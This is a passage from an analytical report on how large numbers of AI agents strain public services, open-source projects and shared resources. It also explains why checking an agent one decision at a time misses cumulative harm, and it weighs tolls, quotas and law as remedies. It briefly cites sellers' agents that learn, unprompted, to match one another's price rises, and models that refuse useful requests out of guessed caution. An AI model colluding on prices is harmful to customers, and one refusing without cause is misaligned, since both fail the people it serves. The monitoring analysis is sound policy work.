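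The figures in the table are long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity can take years to reach them, so a service may seem to be working well for some time after a surge begins. If arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing. At 11 appeals a week, about 52 unanswered appeals build up in a year, and if arrivals then fall to 9, the official needs another year to clear them. Once a public body has found the money for a second official, it may need months to recruit one.

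### Eighty-four possible cases

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for flooding in 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them. They define flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots with web search as agents, and few of their cases involve agents in the stricter sense of software that takes actions for its user. In 87% of the 84 cases, AI made sophisticated legal text easy to produce, and people almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own.

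They divided government into 13 areas, such as health, tax and the courts. For each area in each country, a Google model with web search suggested services that might be experiencing a surge in demand, 2,288 in all. Schmitz discarded 78 of these. For the rest, one model searched for evidence and filled in a standard record, and another criticised the record, for up to five rounds. Schmitz then checked every recommendation to keep or drop a case. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to have made asking easier, evidence of a matching change in demand, and a public statement by an official or another reputable source that linked the change to AI. The last requirement eliminated the most candidates.

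Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both happening in 42. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. Most of the people involved seemed to be acting in good faith, though the collection also includes Brazilians who sought disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates and Americans who filed bulk challenges to other people's voter registrations.

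Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the surges, or how common flooding is. New laws, the economy and publicity also affect demand for a public service. They have yearly figures for only 25 of the cases, and some of those series began to rise before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They recorded only services where they found signs of flooding, so the collection can't show what share of services has the problem. Requiring a public statement probably excluded real cases and may have let in false ones. It also favours cases where officials can recognise AI in the wording of a letter, which they can't do when an agent fills in a short online form.

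They argue that the evidence is hard to dismiss because so many officials in different countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. This is reasonable, but the officials may not be independent. They read the same news about AI, and a manager with a growing backlog may prefer to blame a new technology rather than a staff shortage or bad service. Press coverage has also gone further than the evidence. Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian account of an interview with Schmitz, reports that most of the 84 cases were roughly flat until 2022 and then climbed, although most of the cases have no yearly figures.

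### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues built a matrix to rank services by how likely a flood is and how much harm it would do. Flooding is more likely when capable agents are cheap and widely available, the service's website is easy for them to use, applying used to take a lot of effort, and a successful application is worth a lot. Past effort matters because the harder it was to apply, the more people may have held back.

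The harm depends first on how well the service can handle a surge in requests, for example by processing standard forms automatically. It also depends on how much freedom the government has to respond. A court must deal with every claim that meets the formal requirements, and a benefits office may have a budget that assumes many eligible people won't apply. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its forecasts on past take-up.

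By these criteria, the services most at risk are those that offer money and that people used to avoid because they were complicated, such as civil courts and tax offices. Each person can file only one annual tax return, which limits the volume, but many more people could file where filing is optional. The matrix is based on theory and earlier surges. Schmitz and colleagues have not yet tested whether its factors predict which services come under strain, and they describe the strain so far as moderate.

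### What official records show

Official records allow a closer check on three of the surges that people have linked to AI.

England's Housing Ombudsman decides disputes between social landlords and their residents. It accepted 2,253 cases for investigation in 2020–21 and expected more than 13,000 in 2025–26, according to its *Business Plan 2026-27* (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). The plan predicts a further 60% rise the following year, and a backlog of more than 21,000 cases by early 2028 if nothing changes. Complaining is free for residents, but each decision costs about £2,220. In April, the ombudsman announced that it is hiring almost 80 more caseworkers and raising the yearly fee that landlords pay from £8.03 to £9.64 per home (Housing Ombudsman, 2026).

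Сизов gives a smaller rise, from 2,600 complaints in 2022 to just over 7,000. The second figure appears to be the ombudsman's 7,082 decisions in 2024–25. The number of decisions depends on how much work the staff can finish, so it is a poor guide to how many complaints arrive.

The business plan bases its forecast on past growth, higher standards for landlords and the rising number of complaints that residents take to the second stage of a landlord's complaints process. It does not list residents' use of AI as a cause. Changes in the law can also cause large surges in complaints without AI. Letting Agent Today's *Renters Rights Act triggers huge rise in complaints about letting agents* (2026) reports a 58% rise in complaints to a different ombudsman over the four months to February 2026, which that ombudsman put down to tenants' growing awareness of their rights.

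The second surge is at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American agency that passes consumers' complaints on to financial companies. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Complaints to the CFPB nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Growth then slowed to about 29% a year before complaints roughly doubled in both 2024 and 2025. The timing of the second acceleration is consistent with AI use, but also with other causes. In 2025, 88% of complaints concerned credit reports, which lenders use to judge borrowers. The CFPB blames firms that charge people to "repair" their credit, social media influencers, businesses that dispute accurate information, and AI tools that may act as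 a person's agent. It does not estimate how much each contributed. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) adds that more people now know about the agency, and that households on tight budgets can't afford to ignore a wrongful charge.

Bracken (2026), in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*, reports that Congress's auditors could not verify the CFPB's account because the agency did not answer their questions about its data. By the auditors' count, the agency sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints in the first nine months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. At that rate, the total would grow by about a third this year instead of doubling.

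The CFPB also lost almost 40% of its staff between January 2025 and July 2026, according to GAO's report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Yet of the complaints it sent to companies in 2025, it forwarded 97% within a day, because most of them need no human review. Companies therefore did much of the work of answering.

The German figures need the most correction. Urgent applications to the social courts, which hear disputes about benefits and health insurance, rose by 55% in 2025 in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia. In *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung attributes only part of that rise to AI. Schmitz and colleagues instead cite a report that some social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload to AI. Ordinary claims in North Rhine-Westphalia rose by 9.3%, from 60,671 to 66,308, according to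 Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). That is still fewer than the 89,384 the same courts received in 2018.

Urgent applications are a small part of the courts' caseload. The state's social courts received about 65,560 new cases of all kinds in 2024, according to epd's *Klageverfahren bei NRW-Sozialgerichten leicht rückläufig* (2025), and at most about 4,900 of them could have been urgent. A 55% rise from that number would add about 2,700 cases. With the extra claims included, the total caseload grew by about 13%.

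AI may still explain much of the jump in urgent cases. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the social court's president sees many signs that it does, especially in the second half of the year. But the surge has not yet slowed the courts in Duisburg and Gelsenkirchen, perhaps because seven years of mostly falling caseloads left them with some slack. The average case in Duisburg took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8 the year before. Urgent cases in Gelsenkirchen took about as long as before, roughly 0.8 months, and the court finished 11.6% more cases, according to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). Across the state, however, the courts closed fewer claims than they received, and open claims rose by 4.3%. In Berlin, where cases were already increasing, the social court registered 3,216 more claims and urgent applications than in 2024, according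 to the Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026).

### Claims that people could not make before

Some of these surges may be good news. If AI helps tenants complain about mould on their walls, the extra complaints show how many had been putting up with it because they couldn't write a good letter.

One way to test whether additional requests are spurious is to check how often they succeed. The Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25* reports that the number of decisions rose by 30% in a year, while the share of complaints upheld fell only from 73% to 71%. Applying those rates to the number of decisions suggests that the ombudsman upheld about two-thirds of the additional complaints. Most of them therefore don't appear to be spurious, though the estimate is rough because one case can involve several findings and many of the complaints date from earlier years.

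A valid complaint can also help people who never complained. The ombudsman may order a landlord to look beyond a single case and fix the underlying problem, and 93 landlords received such orders in 2024–25. This positive externality may outweigh the work of reading such complaints.

The American evidence is more mixed. The three main credit bureaus reported closing 2.1 million complaints in 2025 by correcting a record or granting other non-monetary relief, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The increase is very roughly one successful complaint for every four additional complaints the CFPB received. Some of these may not be real corrections, because companies used the category inconsistently and a bureau might delete an accurate entry to avoid a dispute. Companies also returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud, but one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of those returns.

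Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of success in the German social courts had risen. More people now challenge a refusal because doing so is easy. If their success rate stayed the same, more people would win money the law entitles them to, and more would lose after a court had spent hours on their case. The judges' association accepts that chatbots can help claimants, but it warns in the title of its statement that AI also puts valid claims at risk.

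Benefit payments are a transfer from taxpayers to claimants, like the higher hotel price in the earlier example. Society loses the staff time spent on claims, and delays harm other applicants. The money had stayed in the budget only because eligible people found the form too hard, though a finance ministry may still see the payments as the problem. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments deliberately keep such obstacles in place.

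Longer letters are harder to justify, because extra length seldom makes a claim more valid. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, says that most complaints to British councils are now ten times as long as they used to be, according to an organisation of council lawyers, and that one ran to about 200 pages. Some cite foreign court cases that do not apply in Britain, but staff must still read the whole complaint in case it contains a genuine grievance. The number of requests can rise much less than their length. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak.

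### Friction and access

Governments took some action in just over half of the 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in 21, made small changes to the service in 13, and made asking harder or more expensive in 14. Australia considered reintroducing fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked comments from certain internet addresses.

Friction is quick to introduce and worked in earlier surges, so Schmitz and colleagues think it can stop most floods and that unprepared governments will tend to fall back on it. They are more worried about whom it shuts out. In the earlier example, a £20 fee would deter the sender of the complaint worth £10 and, in principle, let through the one worth £180. But a person with £5 left until payday can't pay £20 however strong their case is, while a firm that files claims for a share of the winnings can pay it thousands of times. Charging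 people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places.

Requiring more effort from applicants is also becoming a less effective way to separate strong claims from weak ones. An agent can fill in a long form as easily as a short one, so lengthening the form mainly deters people who don't use AI. Requiring proof of identity works better because it lets a service limit how many requests each person sends. Services can curb long letters with word limits or fixed templates, which some British public bodies have begun to introduce.

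The dispute over the CFPB's new complaint rules shows how hard it is to curb abuse without limiting access. People who open an account must now verify both an email address and a mobile phone number, and a notice tells them to dispute an error with the credit bureau before they complain to the agency. The CFPB says this will leave companies more time for genuine complaints. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, calls the notice "an effort to stifle complaints" and says the law that established the agency doesn't require people to go to the credit bureau first. If complaints now fall, the total alone won't show whether the rules deterred credit-repair firms or people with real errors in their records.

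Adding capacity avoids this trade-off but takes longer. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments start now by checking which services are exposed, linking them to digital identity systems, and finding out which responses the law allows. Loosemore would go further and remove the need to ask. A government that already knows enough about a person's circumstances could, with consent, offer a benefit and ask the person to correct any mistakes. This would require rules precise enough for a machine to apply, and Loosemore accepts that something would be lost.

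### Commons that volunteers and charities run

A government can raise taxes to pay for more staff, but many shared online resources depend on volunteers and donations, and their owners want to keep them free.

arXiv is a non-profit website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Its moderators check that submissions are suitable, and readers have to find the good ones. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, and in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) it called the cap a stopgap response to AI. Times Higher Education reported that submissions nevertheless rose by another 4% in October, to a record 42,152.

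This kind of cap limits the number of papers per submitter but not the number of submitters. At two papers each, about 21,000 people could reach October's total, and most researchers never wrote two papers a month. The cap may still have held the total down, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. It also applies equally to a careful scientist who finishes three good papers in a month and to someone who generates thirty poor ones. The papers in this surge come mostly from people using AI to do research and write it up, so the surge is weak evidence about agents that run errands for users.

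People who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and change, face a similar problem with reports of security flaws. Сизов mentions that companies have found their inboxes full of poor reports written by AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, described the effect on a small team in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025). The project was receiving only about two security reports a week, but each occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. About a fifth of the reports were worthless AI output, and only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe a genuine vulnerability.

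At those rates, a single report uses between 1.5 and 12 hours of skilled work, much of it unpaid, and the team can't ignore reports because one in twenty is real. In January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for them. This lowers the value of success in the earlier inequality instead of raising the cost of sending. It discourages people who send guesses in the hope of a payout, but it also takes money from researchers who find real flaws. Better AI would reduce false reports but not necessarily the work, because a maintainer has to verify and repair every genuine flaw.

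Wikipedia's automated traffic has a different source. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, reported that its bandwidth for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to programs that collect material in bulk to train AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which the foundation stores on servers near them. Programs that copy everything also request obscure pages, which cost more to deliver because they have to come from its central data centres.

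Bulk collection is part of developing AI, like training a model, and would continue even if nobody used an agent to book or buy anything. An agent that looks up one fact for its user sends far fewer requests, and probably for more popular pages. In HUMAN's traffic figures, 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages, so agents are unlikely to be the main burden on an encyclopedia. That could change if millions of them began checking facts on Wikipedia several times a day.

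Chatbot users also affect Wikipedia when they get answers drawn from its articles without visiting the site. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that page views by people had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed AI answers and social media. It found the decline only after it got better at detecting bots, some of which had been counted as human readers. Fewer visits reduce the load on the servers, but they also mean fewer people who might correct an article or donate.

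## Why does checking one decision at a time miss the total?

Each of the 3,682 submissions about the Sydney go-kart track was a short letter that its sender had every right to write. The problem was how many there were. Per-decision review misses this kind of problem because it judges each action or output alone. It is still the usual way to check an AI agent: a filter screens one request, a tester grades one answer, or an investigator reads one agent's log.

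### A limit on each act puts no limit on the total

Suppose a reviewer passes any decision that does less harm than a limit *L*. If *N* decisions each do harm *h*, just below *L*, all of them pass, and

**total harm = N × h**

which has no upper bound. Name any total *T*, and slightly more than *T/h* acceptable decisions will exceed it.

If the limit for each decision is 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide, a billion decisions that add 900 grams each would all pass, and together they would emit 900,000 tonnes. The 100 million agents in the first worked example, making five decisions a day, would reach that total in two days. If a stricter reviewer cut the limit to 100 grams, ten billion decisions that add 90 grams each would all pass, and the same agents would emit 900,000 tonnes in 20 days.

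The stricter limit slows the total's growth without capping it, and it also blocks worthwhile actions. It now rejects a booking that adds 500 grams and saves its user €30, although the damage at €200 a tonne is 10 cents, while still allowing one that adds 90 grams and benefits nobody. Only a limit of zero would cap the total, and that would forbid almost everything an agent does, since even reading a web page uses electricity.

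A better rule would compare the harm of each act with its benefit. If harm is proportional to use and every act that passes does more good than harm, then all of them together do more good than harm, however many there are. So the reviewer goes wrong by rounding a small harm down to nothing, not simply by looking at one act at a time, and the rounding error grows with *N*. But the better rule needs an accurate figure for the harm of one act, which a reviewer can seldom get from a single case.

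### Harm that depends on other agents

On the server described earlier, one more request adds a total of 0.02 seconds to other people's waits when 50 requests arrive each second, and 99 seconds, almost 5,000 times as much, when 99 arrive. The two requests could be identical, in which case a reviewer with only the agent's log couldn't tell which one did more harm.

Showing agents the current load would help, but not always enough. Agents that see the same information can all crowd onto the same server, as they did in the experiment with the recovered server.

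*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the same difficulty for companies. It uses the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for cases where a company can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they belong to. In one example, a few energy retailers compete in a market, and one cuts its price slightly. A large population of customers' agents switches to it at once. The retailer raises its price in response, the agents all leave for the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. Each switch saves a customer money, so no reviewer would stop it.

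Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behavior by the parts of a system doesn't always produce a good result for the whole, and that bad behavior doesn't always produce a bad one. An agent that sends its user down the slower road appears to have failed if you check only its own log, but it may be saving other drivers more time than its user loses. Darius and colleagues conclude that people have to assess such effects at the level of the whole system. Their evidence consists of scenarios, including one about trading agents on a power grid, so it shows how this mismatch could arise but not how often it does. Bariach and Law (2026) argue similarly in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a collective. The road experiment is better evidence because researchers measured the loss.

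### Finding a one-point shift

In the flight experiment described earlier, people chose the greenest of four flights 28% of the time. Suppose an agent chooses it at the same rate, and a new version of the agent chooses it 29% of the time. One booking provides almost no evidence about which version made it. A reviewer who started with even odds and saw the agent choose the greenest flight should put the chance that it was the new version at 50.9%.

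To detect the change, somebody has to compare two large groups of decisions. By the usual standard, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed (5% significance) and should detect a real change 80% of the time (80% power). The number of decisions needed in each group is then about

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to the two standards. With shares of 0.28 and 0.29, the bracket comes to 0.4075 and the squared difference to 0.0001, so each group needs about 32,000 decisions.

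| Share rises from 28% to | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 47% | 100 |
| 33% | 1,300 |
| 29% | 32,000 |
| 28.1% | 3.2 million |

The number of decisions needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a shift one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many decisions to detect. An experiment with 100 choices per group would miss a shift of less than 13 percentage points more than half the time. Yet by the earlier estimate, a shift of one percentage point across 10 million bookings changes emissions by 4,000 tonnes a year.

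A large developer whose agents made 10 million bookings a year would have 32,000 decisions for each group in less than three days. Making those decisions informative is harder, because the formula assumes that they are independent, and decisions by copies of one model that see similar pages may not be. If any two decisions within a group had a correlation of 0.01, then by the effective-number formula 32,000 of them would carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The test therefore has to vary the routes, dates and instructions. A developer that tested 100 kinds of choice in this way should also expect about five false alarms.

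To measure what an agent adds, a study has to include a group of people who book for themselves. A difference between two versions of the agent shows only how much more one adds than the other.

### People outside the exchange

A user who dislikes an agent's choice can complain, give it a low rating or switch to a rival. A driver delayed two seconds by that choice doesn't know the agent exists, and someone who will be born in 2080 can't complain now. Developers therefore get feedback mostly from the people who benefit.

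Sometimes the party best placed to notice a harm also profits from it. Reid and colleagues discuss sellers' agents that learn, without instruction, to match one another's price rises. The sellers profit from the higher prices their customers pay and have little reason to volunteer for monitoring, so Reid and colleagues think the marketplace has to require it.

### How environmental law came to count small effects

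Environmental regulators faced this problem half a century ago. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. But an agency that studied one dam or coal lease at a time could find each one minor while the river basin as a whole deteriorated. In 1982 the ecologist William Odum, borrowing a phrase from the economist Alfred Kahn, called this the tyranny of small decisions. Odum observed that hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts had destroyed about half of the marshes along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, though nobody had ever decided to destroy that much.

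The remedy was cumulative impact assessment. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider pending proposals together if they would jointly affect a region. Two years later, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, told agencies to add each project's effect to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. Its definition of cumulative impact covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

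An assessor starts with the thing at risk, such as a river, rather than with the project. Before adding the new project, the assessor sets a boundary in space and time, lists everything else that draws on the river, and estimates how much the river can bear. Suppose a river can lose 100 million litres a day before its fish start to die, existing users take 97 million, and five farms each apply to take one million. Each farm alone would take only 1% of what the river can spare, but all five would bring the total to 102 million litres a day, which is over the limit.

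The argument about limits has a close parallel in European law. Ireland had required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only on sites of 50 hectares or more. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, because a limit based on size alone could let every project of a certain kind escape assessment even if together they did significant damage. A developer could also avoid assessment by splitting a large site into several small ones.

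The Netherlands tried to combine a limit on each project with a budget for all of them. From 2015, a farm or building project needed no permit if it added less than one mole of nitrogen (14 grams) per hectare per year to a protected nature site. The government was right to set a total allowance for these projects, but the allowance relied partly on uncertain future reductions in nitrogen. The country's highest administrative court struck the scheme down in 2019, and thousands of projects stalled.

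The American version had other weaknesses. The assessor chose the boundary, and a wide enough boundary makes any project look small. Agencies often compared a project's carbon emissions with the world's and called them negligible. In 2016 the Council told them to stop, because every source of climate change is a tiny share of the total. Even a thorough study might change nothing, because the Act requires agencies to look at the effects but lets them approve the project anyway. When an assessment does lead to a refusal, the burden falls on whoever applies last, even though earlier users took most of the water.

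The American duty is now much weaker. The Council deleted its definition of cumulative impact in 2020, restored it in 2022, and withdrew all its regulations under the Act in 2025. In May 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those would be separate projects. Federal agencies may still look at cumulative effects, and some states, including California, require it. The EU still requires developers of large projects to describe how their effects add to those of other projects. Authorities there may approve a plan that threatens a protected nature site only after assessing it "in combination with other plans or projects" and finding that it will not damage the site.

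Someone assessing a request to take water from a river can look up who else holds a licence, but nobody keeps such a list for AI agents. Reid and colleagues explain that on the open internet, no authority issues identities to agents and agents don't interact through a shared platform, so nobody is in a position to count them.

### What developers tell their models about scale

Developers could design the model itself to consider the total effect of its decisions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, comes closest to this. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to look for the best response to all of them. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are curious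 or careful, so Claude should probably tell them. Some other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

The exercise addresses uncertainty about who is asking. It weighs the total harm from a few bad senders against the benefit to the rest. In an aggregate externality, all 1,000 senders may be harmless people who want a table for two, and the damage comes from their number.

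Thinking in policies can still help with that, though less than it might seem. Suppose a booking is worth £1 to each user and costs other people a penny. For 1,000 users, the benefit is £1,000 and the harm is £10, so the policy view gives the same answer as the single case. It only keeps the penny from being rounded to zero. When each extra booking does more harm than the last, the policy view can reverse the answer, but an agent would have to know whether 1,000 or 100,000 others were doing the same. Where copies need to spread out, as on the two roads, a single best response for all of them won't work.

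Anthropic also expects the policy view to help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. The Irish peat developer used the same trick, which depends on one person having a plan. The harm is harder to spot when 100,000 users bring one piece each and nobody has a plan.

The document's factors for weighing a harm include the number of people affected and the difference that Claude's own action makes. The second factor is sensible for information that anyone can look up, but for a harm made of tiny contributions it could justify ignoring every one of them, much as in Sinnott-Armstrong's defence of the Sunday drive. The document covers the sum of small effects on one subject. Claude talks to so many people that nudging each of them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, so it should be careful about doing so. The same reasoning would apply to nudging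 each of them towards a flight with a stop.

*Claude's Constitution* also warns that an error by a system working at this scale can be duplicated across conversations and become harder to correct, and gives this as a reason for Claude to stick to conventional, expected behavior. This is a good safeguard against eccentric mistakes, but it doesn't protect against harm that adds up when many agents do what is expected of them, which is to carry out their users' requests.

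Askell and Carlsmith give a more promising reason to look beyond the single conversation when they explain why Claude should follow Anthropic's specific guidelines. Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal. A guideline on how often to reload a booking page could draw on that knowledge, so the model would not need to guess how many other copies were reloading it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, told agents to limit side effects and prefer reversible actions. This also addresses one agent at a time, and a single request has no side effect large enough to notice.

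### Tests of one model and tests of many agents

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. A typical result is a rate, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. A rate summarises many decisions, and with enough of them it could reveal a bias of one percentage point. But testers normally run each case separately, so one agent's action never changes the conditions another agent faces. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 did describe conversations between two copies of the model, but it covered what they talked about and not any harm to outsiders.

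A population-level test would run many agents together on a shared server or road and measure the joint outcome. The traffic and fishing experiments described earlier and Anthropic's flooded job queue were tests of this kind, but they were research projects, not checks that every new model had to pass.

A developer that wanted such a check would face what Reid and colleagues call the joint evaluation gap. It can't test a rival's agents in its own laboratory, and it doesn't know how their owners have set them up. It can build imitations or use copies of its own agent, but the result then depends on how closely these match the real agents. Reid and colleagues would prefer a shared testing environment that all the companies in a marketplace must use. For agents on the open internet, they report that the infrastructure to monitor whole populations does not yet exist.

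Even a good test goes out of date when the population of agents changes. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers compete for the same scarce slots, and the old result no longer applies. The share of agents also mattered in the two-road example, so a useful test would repeat the run at several population sizes, including sizes the market has not reached.

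Reid and colleagues' detailed, government-funded report on risks from many agents leaves out two topics that they call important and defer to later work. The first is interactions between personal agents when no organisation governs either side. The second is harm that arises "in aggregate" from the widespread use of agents and not from any identifiable failure. The report therefore does not cover the case in which millions of ordinary users each send an agent.

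### Do the EU's systemic-risk rules reach diffuse harm?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk looks wide enough to include aggregate externalities. It covers significant effects on the EU market that result from a model's reach, and foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The number of users is one criterion for deciding which models these extra rules cover.

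The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but a small model can crowd a server by reloading a web page as well as a large one can. Each provider is also responsible for its own model. If ten companies each supply a tenth of the agents on an overloaded service, each could truthfully report that its own contribution was modest, as American agencies did with carbon emissions.

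The code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 to help companies comply names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons capable of mass casualties, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could lead a company to study crowding or emissions, but the code does not name either. The Act separately requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. For an agent that books flights, this omits the emissions from the flights themselves, which are larger. The wording would allow a regulator to ask about diffuse harm, but it does not require anyone to add up the total across companies.

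### Is this a job for law and prices?

One can defend per-decision review on the grounds that it exists to catch an agent that defrauds someone or jumps a waiting list, and that laws, taxes and fees should deal with the totals. Similarly, a building inspector checks one house at a time and isn't blamed for the traffic when a thousand sound houses go up along the same road, which planners and road authorities handle.

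The defence succeeds where a price already covers the harm. A flight within the EU that emits 150 kilograms of carbon dioxide per passenger requires allowances worth about €12 at the current price. If the airline adds that to the fare, an agent that looks for the cheapest ticket takes the emissions into account without needing any climate data. An agent that added its own penalty would count the same harm twice, and the penalty wouldn't reduce emissions under a binding cap. A model asked to weigh diffuse harms may also guess at them and refuse useful requests for no good reason. Anthropic makes a related point when it tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

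For this to work, the charge must be close to the marginal external cost, so for a crowded resource it must rise and fall with the load. It must also apply where the harm occurs, and the person who instructs the agent must bear it. Many of the cases described so far fail at least one of these conditions. Reloading a booking page is free at any hour, and complaining to the Housing Ombudsman is free by design. A flight from Paris to New York falls outside the carbon cap, and people alive in 2080 have had no say in how tight that cap should be.

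Reid and colleagues give another reason not to wait for the law to catch up. They expect monitoring of whole populations to be cheaper to build while agents are still spreading than to add once they operate at scale. Charging for crowding also requires this monitoring, because an authority must first find out how much each extra request harms everyone else, and it can't learn that from one agent's log.

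## Who could limit the total, and at what cost?

The owner of a booking page can count every request, while a single agent's log doesn't show how crowded the page is. Owners can therefore charge for use or ration it without first finding out who built the agents or why they all start at midnight.

### Charging for use

In Pigou's example, all the drivers crowd onto the narrow road, which takes *x* hours if a fraction *x* of them use it, and leave the one-hour wide road empty. A toll on the narrow road can repair this. If drivers value their time at £10 an hour, a £5 toll costs them as much as half an hour of driving, so the two roads are equally attractive when

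**x + 1/2 = 1**

which puts half the drivers on each. If fewer than half take the narrow road, it becomes the cheaper choice and attracts more of them. If more than half take it, some leave. The even split now lasts without anyone directing traffic, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45. The toll equals the marginal external cost at that split.

The drivers are no better off yet. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour plus £5. The whole benefit, an average of £2.50 per driver, goes to whoever collects the toll. If the collector shares the money out equally, everyone ends up £2.50 ahead. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) proved in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* that when delays are linear, tolls equal to the marginal external cost never lower drivers' combined cost in time and money unless the revenue comes back to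 them. A different toll may do better. In Braess's network, where a free shortcut slows everyone down, a toll worth slightly more than half an hour on the shortcut alone keeps drivers off it, so trips shorten again and nobody pays the toll.

A booking page needs a charge that changes with the load. The table uses the earlier server, which can handle 100 requests a second, and assumes that someone whose time is worth £10 an hour is waiting for each request.

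| Requests per second | Charge per request | Charge for 600 reloads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.006p | 3p |
| 90 | 0.25p | £1.50 |
| 99 | 27.5p | £165 |

Few users would pay £165 to keep reloading a page, so the load would fall well before it reached 99. Agents are better suited to such charges than drivers are, because they can follow a price that changes every second. But they might all return as soon as the price drops, just as the electric cars all started charging when cheap electricity began.

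Tolls are harder to set when people value their time differently. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) explains that tolls based only on each road's own traffic then no longer guarantee an improvement, and on some networks they make congestion worse than having no tolls. An earlier survey by Cole and colleagues, *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (2003), reports a more positive result. For traffic between one origin and one destination, some set of tolls always produces the lowest total travel time, as long as everyone minds paying at least a little. But finding those tolls requires knowing the whole network and how its users trade time against money.

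Even a well-set toll favours wealthier drivers as well as those in a hurry. If half of Pigou's drivers value an hour at £20 and the other half at £5, any toll between £2.50 and £10 splits them evenly between the two roads, with the first group taking the fast road every day.

### Quotas and lotteries

Under rationing, access does not depend on wealth. If a site accepts one request from each agent every 20 seconds, 100,000 agents can make at most 5,000 successful requests a second. A quota suits a crowded resource whose owner knows its capacity, but it treats urgent and trivial requests alike.

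A lottery also removes the reward for speed. If the restaurant takes entries all day and draws the winners of its 40 tables at midnight, one request sent at noon is as good as 600 sent at the last minute. The 100,000 agents then send one request each, or little more than one a second over the day. Luck decides who gets a table, not how much they want it, and because entering takes no effort, people who barely want a table will enter too. A deposit would put some of them off.

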